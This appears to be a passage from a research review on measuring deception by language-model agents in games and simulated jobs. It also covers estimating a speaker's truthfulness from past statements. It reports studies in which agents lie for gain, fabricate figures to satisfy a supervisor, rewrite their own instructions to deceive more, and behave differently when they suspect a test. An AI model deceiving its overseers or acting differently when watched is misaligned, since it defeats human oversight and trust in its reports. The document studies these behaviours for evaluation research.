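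Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, applied a related model to skill at deception. In their Mini-Mafia game, a mafioso and a detective who knows the mafioso's identity each try to convince a villager. The villager's vote normally decides the game. They model the mafioso's probability of winning, $p$, as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = v\,(m-d),$$

where $m$ is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, $d$ the detective's skill at disclosing the truth and $v$ the villager's sensitivity to the difference. If $m-d=1$, the mafioso wins 73% of games with a villager of sensitivity 1, and 50% with one of sensitivity 0, who effectively votes at random. The listener matters a great deal in practice. Villagers running on Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7% of the time and those running on Claude Sonnet 4 only 50.6%, so the same mafioso would look far more skilled against the latter.

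Ten language models can fill the three roles in 1,000 ways, but Costa and Vicente estimated the 30 parameters of their statistical model from only 140 combinations, with 100 games each. For combinations left out of the fitting, the statistical model's squared error was 0.0073. This is only about a quarter lower than the error of about 0.0099 from always predicting 35.4%, the mafioso's overall win rate. It is 76.6% lower than the error from always predicting 50%, but that baseline is easy to beat because the mafioso won far fewer than half the games.

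The formula reduces the data needed, but its predictions for three different models are untested because at least two roles in every game ran on the same model. It also has no pair effect, so it would not capture a mafioso that is especially good at fooling one particular villager. And because it describes who wins, it can't show how often anyone lied. To measure that, a researcher must label the statements and fit the effects to those labels.

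## Separating the agent's honesty from pressure and instructions

An agent that faces the same opponents throughout a game may still lie more in a crisis than in a quiet round. Crises tend to come late, because supplies run down, deadlines approach and failures accumulate, so pressure is the hardest influence to separate from drift. A researcher can give every model the same roles and opponents, but an ordinary game has few easy late rounds or desperate early ones to compare.

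Suppose an agent deceives in 10% of rounds when supplies are ample and 40% when they are scarce, and these rates stay the same throughout the game.

| | Rounds with scarce supplies | Deception rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 10% | 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13% |
| Late | 80% | 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40% = 34% |

The rate rises by 21 percentage points even though the agent responds to scarcity in the same way throughout. The same effect could explain the rise in fabrication in Shi's settlement game, where supplies also ran down.

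### Whether models lie more when it pays

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, tested whether models respond to incentives when nobody tells them to deceive. In their game, the model and another player each choose A or B. The model chooses first, in secret, then writes a message before the other player chooses. A trial counted as deceptive if the message named one option and the model had chosen the other. Eight models, all now old, played each version of the game 144 times.

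In Matching Pennies, one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so a model can gain by misleading its opponent. In Stag Hunt, both players earn the most if they both make the high-value choice. In a game called Nihilism, nobody earns anything. In one variant of Matching Pennies, the message arrived after the opponent's choice, when a lie could no longer help. In another, the prompt also included the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong".

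| Deceptive trials | Matching Pennies | Stag Hunt | Nihilism | Message too late | Moral reminder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16% | 13% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 22% | 6% | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 28% | 22% | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28% | 24% | 3% | 3% | 10% |
| Llama 3 70B | 49% | 42% | 22% | 17% | 40% |

All five deceived significantly more in ordinary Matching Pennies than in Nihilism or when the message came too late. The other three models deceived in 8% of trials or fewer in every version. So at least some models lie more when lying benefits them, and changing payoffs during a game can change their honesty without any drift. But deception did not always follow incentives. Only Claude 3 Opus deceived significantly less in Stag Hunt, and Llama 3 70B misstated its choice in 22% of trials where nothing was at stake.

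Taylor and Bergen also ran three games of Matching Pennies in a row. The payoffs stayed the same, so growing pressure could not affect the trend. They had predicted more deception in the third game than in the first, but deception fell from 16% to 5% of trials across the eight models. The models may have become more honest. However, only messages that named a choice could count as deceptive, so the rate would also fall if the models' messages became vaguer.

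### Pressure in a simulated job

In *LH-Deception*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied pressure over a longer stretch of work. A performer agent completes 14 consulting tasks for a startup, from analysing the market to planning the launch. A supervisor agent rates each attempt and either accepts it or asks for another, up to three attempts per task. After the run, an auditor (GPT-5) reads the history and labels each attempt. It counts false statements, concealment and evasion as deceptive if the performer plausibly meant to gain by misleading the supervisor. Three human annotators labelled 155 attempts, and the auditor agreed with them at a kappa of 0.73.

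Each task has a 50% chance of coming with a disruptive event. The software draws the event at random from five categories (conflicting goals, competition, moral dilemmas, orders from above and missing information) and four levels of pressure. In one event at the lowest level, the sales team would like to highlight strong figures and the compliance team suggests adding notes on method. At the critical level, the same disagreement puts a $2 million pilot project at risk. Every model faced the same events and completed 20 runs.

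Deception rates ranged from 21.4% of attempts for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79.3% for DeepSeek V3-0324. The models faced identical events, so differences in events can't explain the gap. In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues kept the events the same and changed only their pressure level.

| | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20.7% ± 5.8 | 35.6% ± 11.1 | 38.0% ± 6.7 | 47.8% ± 7.6 |
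| GPT-4o | 45.8% ± 15.2 | 58.2% ± 7.5 | 64.7% ± 10.9 | 50.6% ± 13.6 |

DeepSeek's rate rose by 27 points from low to critical pressure. If the conditions were independent, the standard error of that change is about 10 points, so the rise is probably real. GPT-4o's rate rose by 19 points from low to high pressure, with a standard error of 19 points. Its rate then fell at critical pressure, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its tendency to remind itself to be honest at that level, but chance could easily produce a drop of that size.

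The wording of the events changes along with the stakes. In the high-pressure version of the dispute, the sales team "DEMANDS" bold claims and the compliance team "THREATENS" to block them, while the mildest version uses neutral office language. The model may therefore be reacting to the dramatic wording as well as to the money at risk.

The published rates are averages over whole runs, so they can't show drift. Comparing the first seven tasks with the last seven would not isolate drift either, because both the tasks and the pool of events change halfway through. The auditor could also create an apparent trend. Across four models, it flagged an average of 7.1 percentage points more attempts when it had access to the history than when it judged single steps. One passage in the paper describes this history as everything up to the attempt being judged. The auditor would then have more earlier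 statements to check a late attempt against, so it would catch more deception late in a run even if the performer's honesty were constant. But the printed prompt gives the auditor all rounds, which would largely avoid the problem.

Xu and colleagues also describe "chains of deception", in which small lapses grow into fabrications. In their example, Qwen3-235B cited files from earlier tasks without saying where they came from, and the supervisor approved the work. In the next task, Qwen invented a figure, claiming that 33% of lost customers had left for a particular reason. But that task came with an event in which the board demanded proof that the product was ready, and the printed example lists no event for the first task. Qwen might have invented the figure under that pressure even if its earlier work had been flawless.

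### Permission to lie

Instructions can shift honesty as much as pressure does. In the shared-biosphere simulation of *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, the share of dishonest declarations rose from 44% to 65% when agents were given permission to lie. Agents without this permission had not been forbidden to lie, so the 44% does not measure defiance of a ban. All 20 agents in a simulation received the permission, so each also faced opponents who had it. To measure how permission affects an agent's own tendency to lie, a researcher would give it to one agent at a time.

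Some of the mismatches may not be lies. Agents declared a target one turn before attacking, and another agent could eliminate that target in the meantime. An agent that then attacked someone else would count as having lied. Such cases would become more common during a game if eliminations did.

A further experiment in the same simulation showed no sign that scarcity increases lying. Games started with either 2,000 or 10,000 units of the shared resource. Every game with the smaller stock ended with the resource exhausted, and every game with the larger one ended with several survivors, but 65–70% of declarations were dishonest in both conditions. Telling the agents how much remained did not change this range, although they made more empty threats and attacked fewer undeclared targets. The claim in the paper's introduction that this information reduced lying contradicts its results. There were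 only five games per condition, and all agents had permission to lie, so scarcity might matter more in other settings. In the simulation's other experiments, agents couldn't see the total stock, so its decline could not have put direct pressure on them. Researchers should therefore record what each agent knew about the shortage as well as how severe it was.

*Evolving Deception* also compared agents with and without permission. Two agents bid for a client's contract. Each knows its own abilities, costs and timetable, while the client sees only what the bidders say. An agent can then review a session, draw a lesson from it and rewrite its own instructions. The experiment allows only one such revision, so it compares agents before and after that revision but can't show how they change over several. The figures below are averages over its six models, calculated from the published results.

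| | Before revision | After revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts won, deception allowed | 7% | 41% |
| Contracts won, deception not mentioned | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with a falsehood, deception allowed | 94% | 95% |
| Sessions with a falsehood, deception not mentioned | 88% | 94% |
| Deceptive share of turns, deception allowed | 67% | 76% |
| Deceptive share of turns, deception not mentioned | 48% | 63% |

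After the revision, agents won more often and deceived in more of their turns. The paper claims that the gap between the two settings disappears. This is nearly true for the share of sessions with a falsehood, but both settings were already close to 100% on that measure. For the share of deceptive turns, the gap shrank only from 18 to 13 points.

Two odd results make these measures hard to trust. First, the figures before revision match those from single-turn bidding, where an agent submits one proposal. With one turn per session, the share of deceptive turns should equal the share of sessions with a falsehood, but they are 48% and 88%. Second, when the researchers guided agents towards honest strategies, Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after unguided revision. The researchers interpret this as more intense rhetoric, although they define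 the measure as a count of deceptive claims. Either the guidance failed badly or the auditor counted something other than deception.

The same process can occur in any game where agents write down notes or strategies between rounds. A researcher can test whether the notes caused a change by swapping them, giving an agent in round 2 the notes it wrote by round 8 and an agent in round 8 the notes it had in round 2.

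### Scheduling the pressure

The most direct way to separate the effect of pressure from the effect of time is to randomize when pressure occurs. In the settlement game, for instance, the software could toss a coin each round to decide whether a drought strikes, so that droughts are about equally common in early and late rounds. With only ten rounds, coin tosses could put most of the droughts in one half of the game, so it is safer to place the same number at random in each half. The effects of a drought also have to be temporary. If each drought destroyed supplies for good, the losses would add up and late rounds would again be the hardest.

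The random events in LH-Deception partly meet this requirement, but the supervisor's pressure is not randomised. Under its instructions, the supervisor may become "increasingly impatient" as attempts pass without enough progress, and its trust in the performer carries over from one task to the next.

A fuller design tests both early and late rounds under both low and high scarcity. Some episodes start with few supplies, and others receive a delivery shortly before the late rounds. The remaining episodes could receive a delivery of something useless, so that the delivery itself doesn't affect the comparison. The invented results below show what this design can distinguish.

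| Deception rate | Early, ample | Early, scarce | Late, ample | Late, scarce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hana | 10% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Ivo | 10% | 40% | 25% | 55% |
| Jun | 10% | 40% | 10% | 60% |

Hana has not drifted. Ivo has become less honest in both conditions, and Jun only when supplies are scarce. The logistic model for drift can capture these patterns with two more terms:

$$\log\frac{p_{g,i,t}}{1-p_{g,i,t}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \lambda S_{g,t} + \eta S_{g,t}\,t + u_g.$$

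Here $S_{g,t}$ is 1 if supplies are scarce in round $t$ of episode $g$ and 0 if they are ample, and $\lambda$ is the effect of scarcity in Round 0. Drift is $\beta_1$ when supplies are ample and $\beta_1 + \eta$ when they are scarce. Unless the experiment is designed to prevent it, nearly all the scarce rounds would come late in the episode, making $\beta_1$ very hard to distinguish from $\lambda$.

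### Restarting from a saved state

Saved states allow an even closer comparison. The researcher makes two copies of a game saved at the start of round 8. The settlement has two units of water left in one copy, while a delivery has just raised this to ten in the other. The researcher then runs each copy many times. Everything before the delivery is identical, so a difference in deception must come from the change in supplies.

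This comparison measures the effect of scarcity at one point in the game. To measure the effect of the previous seven rounds, the researcher can give a fresh agent the same supplies and number of rounds left, but no history. If the fresh and experienced agents both deceive 40% of the time, the earlier rounds have not changed the agent's honesty in that situation.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) uses a tightly controlled design of this sort. The model plays a guessing game with ten numbered options, and the options and target are the same in every condition. A program writes the five questions and their answers, so the model can't change the course of the conversation. The conditions differ only in particular clauses, such as one that mentions the model's choice in an earlier, finished game. Researchers could do the same in games with several agents by fixing the transcript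 and changing one sentence.

The changed condition has to fit the history. If the agents have spent three rounds discussing their thirst, ten units of water that appear without explanation will look like an error. The reruns also share a past, so 100 runs from one saved state provide a lot of information about that state but very little about the model in general. Saving 20 states from 20 episodes and running each five times takes about the same compute and is far more informative.

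### When the agent's own lies cause the scarcity

Without a designed experiment, a researcher might compare rounds in which supplies were equally scarce. This can mislead if earlier lies caused the scarcity. Suppose half of the agents lie in 50% of rounds and the other half in 10%, regardless of supplies or round. Early in the game, supplies are scarce in 20% of rounds for both groups. Later, supplies are scarce in 80% of the frequent liars' rounds because they have sent their teams to the wrong places, but still in only 20% of the other group's rounds.

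| Deception rate | Early rounds | Late rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scarce supplies | (0.2 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%) / 0.4 = 30% | (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%) / 1.0 = 42% |
| Ample supplies | (0.8 × 50% + 0.8 × 10%) / 1.6 = 30% | (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10%) / 1.0 = 18% |
| All rounds | 30% | 30% |

Deception rises by 12 points in the scarce rounds only because those rounds contain more of the frequent liars than before. The unadjusted rate, 30% in both halves, is the correct one here.

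Following each agent separately would solve the problem in this example. Epidemiologists, who often study treatments that depend on the results of earlier treatments, use a more general method called inverse probability weighting. The researcher uses the game's history to estimate how likely scarcity was for each agent in each round, then weights each scarce round by one divided by that probability. A scarce late round gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 for a frequent liar and 1/0.2 = 5 for an honest agent. The two groups then count equally, and the weighted rate is 30%. The method works only if the history contains everything that influenced both scarcity and lying, and if each kind of agent sometimes faced scarcity and sometimes didn't.

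Run length in LH-Deception raises the same difficulty. Across the eleven models, those that needed more attempts also deceived more, with a correlation of 0.72. Xu and colleagues suggest that weaker models resort to deception because they struggle to satisfy the supervisor. But the supervisor is also instructed to withhold approval when it discovers severe deception, which leads to another attempt, so deception can make runs longer. Comparing only third attempts would select cases in which the supervisor had already rejected the work twice, sometimes because of deception.

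If an agent's lie in round 3 empties the water tank and the agent then lies more because water is scarce, adjusting for scarcity removes those later lies from the agent's measured drift. The adjustment is appropriate for testing whether the agent's tendency to lie has changed, but not for estimating how much deception to expect from such an agent in a long game, because the agent helped create the conditions in which it lied.

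### Longer histories and different words

Even if the pressure stays constant, an agent has more text to read in later rounds. It may lose track of facts or give less weight to an honesty instruction it read at the start. The researcher can test this by restarting a late round with a short summary in place of the full history, or by adding harmless text to an early round until it is as long as the late one. Three of the five questions in the guessing game of *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* are filler of this kind. They don't narrow down the answer, but they give every game the same number of turns. Shi's settlement game shows agents only a summary of their last two rounds, which limits the growth of the text but also hides older betrayals. To check whether an honesty instruction fades, the researcher can repeat it in every round of some episodes and compare those episodes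 with the rest.

The wording should otherwise stay the same from round to round, because small changes can have large effects. The moral reminder in Taylor and Bergen's study reduced GPT-4 Turbo's deception from 16% to zero. Changing the labels in a prisoner's dilemma from A and B to "cooperate" and "defect" raised the deception rate across the eight models from 31% of trials to 50%. Claude 3 Opus went from 30% to 71%, while Mixtral dropped from 13% to 3%. If a game's software began to describe other players' moves as "betrayals" after relations soured, the new word alone could alter the agents' honesty.

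### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently because it thinks it is playing a game or being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models recognise evaluations, notes that this can bias results in either direction. A model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because a simulation has no real consequences.

Evidence is mixed on how much models' awareness of being tested affects their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews a study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that models' remarks about being tested had little causal effect on their behaviour. It also reviews a study by Schoen and colleagues, who found that reasoning about being evaluated made covert actions less frequent. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises work by Abdelnabi and Salem, who altered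 models' internal awareness of being tested and found effects that differed between models in both size and direction. Researchers therefore can't apply the same correction to every model.

Models also vary a great deal in how often they suspect they are being tested. *Trilemma* (2026) ran seven open-weight models in groups of five agents and used a judge to look for signs of this suspicion. The judge found them in 90 of 350 agents, 71 of which ran on two DeepSeek models. A gap in honesty between two models could therefore partly reflect how readily each suspects a test.

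A researcher measuring drift needs to know whether the agent's suspicion of being tested grows during the game. An agent might accept one drought as part of the story but start to suspect a test at the third. The researcher can count remarks about testing in each round, but needs a careful definition of which remarks to include. *Value Leakage* (2026) instructs its judge to treat any comment about a "simulated environment" as a sign of awareness. If the prompt openly describes the task as a game, such comments only repeat what the agent already knows. *Trilemma* usefully separates agents that suspect an evaluation from those that only notice a simulation.

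A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* discusses a model that researchers trained to add type hints, a kind of annotation, to its Python code whenever it recognised a test. The model sometimes added them without mentioning a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls evaluation awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument".

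A researcher can partly check whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects the result by restarting a round from a saved state with different added sentences. One says that the game is a test of honesty, and the other says that the agents control a real water supply. If the deception rate is the same both times, suspicion probably isn't affecting the result, though the model may not believe either sentence. In the fatal-room version of Four Bridges, a warning of permanent elimination barely changed most models' behaviour, which is hard to interpret because the models may not have believed the warning.

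### Whether honesty in games carries over

A model's behavior in a game is at best a guide to how it will behave elsewhere, but there is some evidence that rankings of models carry over between similar settings. In Taylor and Bergen's published counts, the eight models rank in almost the same order in Matching Pennies as in the prisoner's dilemma with options A and B, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The correlation falls to 0.73 when the options in the prisoner's dilemma are labeled "cooperate" and "defect". These games share their format and nearly all of their wording, so this is an easy test of transfer.

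Xu and colleagues repeated their experiment with a different job, planning a student hackathon.

| Deception rate | Startup consulting | Hackathon planning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 31% | 56% |
| o3 | 41% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 89% |

The three models stayed in the same order, but that would happen by chance one time in six. Their rates were all 21 to 25 percentage points higher in the new job. GPT-4o also deceived far more often in the consulting tasks than on DeceptionBench, a benchmark of single prompts, where its rate was 29%. Xu and colleagues infer that a model can pass a static test and still fail in longer work. That may well be true, but the two tests define and judge deception differently. Xu and colleagues' similar comparison with SnitchBench is even less informative because that benchmark tests whether models report wrongdoing to the authorities.

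*Evolving Deception* reports that deceptive strategies transfer well. After a revision that encouraged deception in one bidding scenario, Gemini and Qwen won in all nine new scenarios. But this result shows only that the models won, and all nine scenarios were bids for contracts. LieCraft provides evidence against easy transfer, since changing only the cover story changed whether Qwen2.5 usually cooperated.

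All of these studies compare one artificial setting with another, so they can't test Casey and colleagues' concern that models may give less weight to consequences in a game. A better study would measure the same models in a game and in ordinary work, using one definition of deception. For example, it could record whether a coding agent reports a failed test in its summary, both with and without a deadline. The researchers could then check whether the models that lie most in the game also hide the most failures, and whether the models most affected by pressure in one setting are also the most affected by it in the other.

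Such a study would need many models. With ten models, a correlation of 0.6 between the two settings would have a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.89, so the game might predict behaviour at work very well or not at all. With thirty, the interval would run from about 0.31 to 0.79.

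## Estimating a truthfulness prior from behaviour

A record of past statements can also be used to estimate a truthfulness prior, which is the probability, before anyone checks, that a speaker's next statement is true. A player who hears that the medbay is empty needs this prior to decide whether to go there. An outside evaluator who plans to let a model report to a team needs it to predict how often the reports will be true. The evaluator can estimate it from the logs of many episodes, while the player has only a partial view of one unfinished game.

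### Counting true and false statements

Let $\theta$ be the probability that an agent's next statement is true. The observer doesn't know $\theta$, but can describe which values are plausible with a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

$$\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}.$$

If the agent then makes $n$ statements and $k$ of them turn out to be true, the probability of that record is proportional to $\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}$. Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions. The result is another Beta distribution, with $\alpha+k$ in place of $\alpha$ and $\beta+n-k$ in place of $\beta$. Its mean is the forecast:

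$$\Pr(\text{next statement true}) = \frac{\alpha+k}{\alpha+\beta+n}.$$

The starting values work like statements the observer counted before the game. Beta(2,2) is equivalent to two true statements and two false ones, so the forecast starts at 50% and changes quickly as the observer gathers evidence.

In an invented game, Kai makes 20 statements, 18 of them true. The distribution becomes Beta(20,4) and the forecast is 20/24, or 83%. With 95% probability, $\theta$ lies between 66% and 95%.

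This calculation needs accurate labels, so an observer who relies on a judge should first correct the counts for the judge's errors. It also assumes that every statement has the same chance of being true, which is wrong for an agent that responds to incentives.

### Truth that costs nothing

Suppose that Kai had nothing to gain by lying in 15 of its 18 true statements. It could have gained by lying in each of Kai's other five statements, true and false, and it told the truth in three of them. Starting again from Beta(2,2) and counting only those five statements gives Beta(5,4), with a mean of 56% and a 95% interval from 25% to 84%.

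The two forecasts answer different questions. If $c$ is the share of statements for which the truth is costly, then

$$\Pr(\text{true}) = c\,\theta_{\text{costly}} + (1-c)\,\theta_{\text{free}}.$$

The 83% figure is reasonable for a statement from the same mix as before, in which Kai stood to gain from lying a quarter of the time. A listener who knows that Kai would gain from a lie now should use 56%.

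If Kai had never faced a costly truth, its record would contain no information about $\theta_{\text{costly}}$. An agent that is always truthful and one that is truthful only when the truth is costless would produce the same record, however long. Statisticians call such a parameter unidentified. After 1,000 costless truths, the forecast for a costly one would still be the observer's initial 50%, unless the observer assumed that the two rates were related.

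When telling the truth would not disadvantage an agent, its false statements are probably mistakes, like those of the innocent players in QUACK. An observer can estimate the agent's rate of honest errors from what it says in these situations, and its willingness to lie only from what it says when the truth would disadvantage it.

To sort the statements, the observer has to work out what payoff a lie would have brought each time, as when counting opportunities to lie. An evaluator with the log and the payoffs can often do this, but a player may not be able to. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, study a player who faces a series of opponents and announces an action to each one, each time after privately learning something about its own payoffs. An opponent might know how often the player had kept its word without knowing how often a lie would have given it a higher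 payoff.

### Many truths before one lie

A speaker can exploit a listener who counts truths as evidence of honesty even when the speaker gave up nothing by telling them. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a listener who must decide whether to trust an adviser with uncertain motives. The adviser becomes credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and in some situations then benefits from exploiting that reputation. In the game, the good adviser always tells the truth, while the bad adviser, whose interests are opposed to the listener's, sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it. According to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), such models typically show early trust-building followed by exploitation, after which trust is gone.

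A simplified ten-round game with invented payoffs shows why. A lie that the listener believes earns the speaker 1 point in each of the first nine rounds and 10 points in the last. The listener discovers every lie at the end of the round and never believes that speaker again. A bad speaker who lies in the first round therefore earns 1 point in total, while one who tells the truth for nine rounds and lies in the last earns 10.

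An observer who starts from Beta(2,2) and counts the nine true statements forecasts a true statement in round 10 with a probability of 11/13, or 85%. A listener who considers motives would reason differently. Let $\lambda$ be the probability that the speaker is good, and $q$ the probability that a bad speaker tells the truth in an early round. After one true statement, the probability that the speaker is good becomes

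$$\lambda' = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)\,q}.$$

A true statement is evidence of good intentions only to the extent that a bad speaker would have lied. In this game a bad speaker always tells the truth early on, so $q = 1$ and $\lambda$ doesn't change. A listener who began at 70% should still be at 70% after nine true statements. If bad speakers lied in one early round out of five, so that $q = 0.8$, the same nine statements would raise the probability to 95%.

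In Sobel's version the good adviser never says anything false, so a single false statement identifies a bad one. In *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992), Benabou and Laroque extended the model to advisers with unreliable information, and found that a manipulator can then deceive the public repeatedly without ever being fully exposed. If a good speaker is wrong 20% of the time and a bad one says something false half the time, one false statement lowers a listener's confidence that the speaker is good from 70% to 48%, rather than to zero. The same problem arises with language-model agents, because honest agents make memory errors that look the same as lies.

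Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, asked what happens if the good adviser also chooses what to say. The true state is 0 or 1, and the adviser's information is correct with probability $\gamma$. A good adviser wants the listener's action to match the state. A bad adviser always wants a high action, so it has a reason to report 1 whatever it has seen. A report of 1 therefore damages the adviser's reputation even if it turns out to be true.

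Reputation matters to the good adviser because it determines how much the listener will react later. In the last period the good adviser tells the truth and the bad one always reports 1. On hearing 1, the listener chooses the action

$$\frac{1-\lambda+\lambda\gamma}{2-\lambda}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.8$, this is 0.60 if the listener is 50% sure that the adviser is good, and 0.75 if the listener is 90% sure. A good adviser who expects more important decisions later may therefore report 0 now after seeing 1, to keep the listener's trust. A villager in Werewolf could have a similar motive to hide that it was alone with the victim. It would then be making a false statement even though it wants the group to win, and a prior that counted the statement against it would underestimate its truthfulness in later rounds where it no longer has to protect its reputation.

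When stakes rise during a game, a player gives up little by behaving well early on. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, found that when the possible conflict of interest is large, both sides do best by starting with small decisions and moving on to bigger ones. In their model the listener has the hidden bias, and may act against it for a while so that the speaker keeps sending honest information. Each period's stakes are $4b^2$ times those of the period before, where $b$ is the size of the possible bias. With $b = 1$ and three periods, the shares of the total are 5%, 19% and 76%. Good behaviour in the first two periods would then cover less than a quarter of the total stakes, and in the last period a biased player has no reason to keep the speaker's trust.

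### When nobody confirms what was true

So far the observer has learned afterwards whether each statement was true, but players in hidden-role games often don't find out. *Marginal Reputation* (2024) considers listeners who see all of a speaker's past messages but not the facts behind them. The messages alone don't identify the speaker's strategy, because repeated reports that "the medbay is empty" could come from an honest agent in a game with few killings or from a liar in a game with many.

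Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm (2022), in *A Reputation Game Simulation*, built a game around this difficulty. The agents are simple programs rather than language models, and they talk only about how honest each of them is. In each round, every agent starts one conversation, choosing a partner to talk to and an agent to talk about, who can be either of the two speakers or a third agent. Each agent $a$ has a fixed honesty $x_a$, the frequency with which it reports its real opinion. All of them try to appear as honest as possible to the others.

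An agent stores its opinion of each other agent as a Beta distribution with two numbers, which work like counts of honest and dishonest statements. Both start at zero, so every honesty level is equally plausible at first. When a message arrives, the receiver estimates the probability $w$ that it was honest. In the case of an honest message the receiver should learn from its content and add an honest statement to the sender's record, and in the case of a lie it should ignore the content and add a dishonest one. Since it rarely knows which is right, the correct new belief is a mixture of the two. In the notation used above, the mixture has a mean of

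$$\frac{\alpha + w}{\alpha+\beta+1}.$$

The mixture is no longer a Beta distribution, so the program replaces it with the Beta distribution that loses the least information.

Most agents "blush" in 10% of their lies, so a receiver who sees a blush knows the message was false. A receiver learns little from this signal alone. With a Beta(2,2) prior on the sender's honesty, the probability that a message without a blush was honest is $0.5/(0.5+0.5\times0.9) = 53\%$, and the sender's expected honesty rises from 50% to 50.5%. A blush lowers it to 40%. Enßlin and colleagues describe their "deaf" agents, which use blushes and reputation but ignore what a message says, as very slow learners.

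Other agents also use the content of messages to judge honesty. They treat a speaker's surprisingly unflattering statement about itself as a confession, and "critical" agents become sceptical of messages that differ sharply from what they already believe. Liars can exploit this, since a good lie shifts the listener's current opinion only slightly. "Smart" agents try to counter such lies by checking whether a message looks more like the speaker's own view or like a slightly altered copy of the listener's.

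In this design, agents more readily believe the next message from an agent with a good reputation, which helps to preserve that reputation. Enßlin and colleagues report that echo chambers and frozen group opinions can arise, and that an agent can win over a victim almost completely by praising itself intensively. So an evaluator can't treat one agent's trust in another as independent evidence, because the trusted agent may have talked it into that opinion.

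The simulation avoids the identification problem by assuming that each agent lies at random, with the same probability whatever is at stake. A single number can therefore describe an agent's honesty, so a Beta belief suits such an agent much better than it would suit the speaker in Sobel's model.

### WOLF's conflicting base rates

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark based on the game Werewolf, looks like a good source for a prior because it labels every statement. It reports 100 games, each with eight language-model agents: four villagers, two werewolves, a seer who can inspect one player's role each night, and a doctor who can protect one player from the werewolves. The werewolves won 70 games, the villagers won 10, and 20 had no winner.

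After each statement, the speaker privately marks it as honest or as one of four kinds of deception. An omission leaves out relevant information, a distortion presents facts misleadingly, misdirection draws attention to something less relevant, and a fabrication is entirely false. These labels record what the speaker admits to, and Agarwal and colleagues concede that asking for them may change how an agent behaves.

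The paper reports inconsistent rates of deception. According to the abstract, werewolves deceived in 31% of their turns. In the results, 69.4% of all statements were deceptive by the speakers' own labels. The table of deception types lists 284 deceptive statements among 710 (40%), and the table of roles adds up to 235 among 324 (72.5%). The stated 69.4% would be 225 of 324, so an error of ten statements may explain the difference between the results and the table of roles. The total number of statements is also unclear. The abstract mentions 7,320, and 100 games at the reported average of 32.4 statements would yield 3,240, but the table of roles covers only 324.

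| Role | Statements | Deceptive by own label | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Villager | 150 | 107 | 71% |
| Werewolf | 74 | 56 | 76% |
| Seer | 61 | 45 | 74% |
| Doctor | 39 | 27 | 69% |

Villagers called themselves deceptive almost as often as werewolves did. The gap was about 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6 even if all statements were independent. Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers often reported hedging and cautious omissions as deception. If so, the label applies to both a killer's false alibi and an innocent player's reticence, and is of very little help in deciding which agents to distrust.

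A player's forecasts would differ greatly depending on which rate from this paper it used as its starting prior. In the table, each rate has the weight of ten earlier statements. The last column shows the forecast after four honest statements, because a player in WOLF makes about four statements per game.

| Source of the rate | Deceptive share | Starting prior for honesty | Forecast after four honest statements |
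| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract, werewolves' turns | 31% | Beta(6.9, 3.1) | 78% |
| Table of deception types | 40% | Beta(6, 4) | 71% |
| Text, all statements | 69.4% | Beta(3.1, 6.9) | 50% |

With enough data, the choice of prior would hardly matter. After 100 statements, 80 of them honest, all three forecasts would be between 75% and 79%. But no player hears that many statements from one opponent in a game of this length, so the forecasts depend mostly on the starting prior.

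All of these also forecast whether a speaker is being honest, not whether a statement is true. Of the 284 deceptive statements in the table of types, 129 were omissions, which can consist entirely of true sentences. Only 28 were fabrications, or 4% of all statements. A listener who only wants to know whether the medbay is empty should care most about fabrications and about honest mistakes, which the self-labels don't record. Omissions matter to a listener who wants to know what the speaker is hiding.

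### Suspicion and honesty

In WOLF, the other players also rate their suspicion of each statement from 0 to 1. The program combines each new rating $s$ with the observer's earlier suspicion of that player:

$$D_{\text{new}} = 0.7\,s + 0.3\,D_{\text{old}}.$$

The latest statement gets 70% of the weight, the one before it 21% and the one before that 6.3%. The running score therefore averages out noise only as well as 1.86 equally weighted statements would, a figure found by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared weights. A single statement rated 90% raises an observer's suspicion from 20% to 69%. These weights hardly allow trust to settle, though Agarwal and colleagues say that under this rule it settles only after repeated patterns. An observer's new rating may also take earlier statements into account, which would make the score depend on them more than the formula shows.

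Observers' average suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% in the early rounds to 62% at the end, while their suspicion of villagers and the doctor stayed at 44–46%. This doesn't show that werewolves became less honest, because observers may have gathered more evidence about players who behaved the same throughout. The paper doesn't report the werewolves' self-labelled deception round by round.

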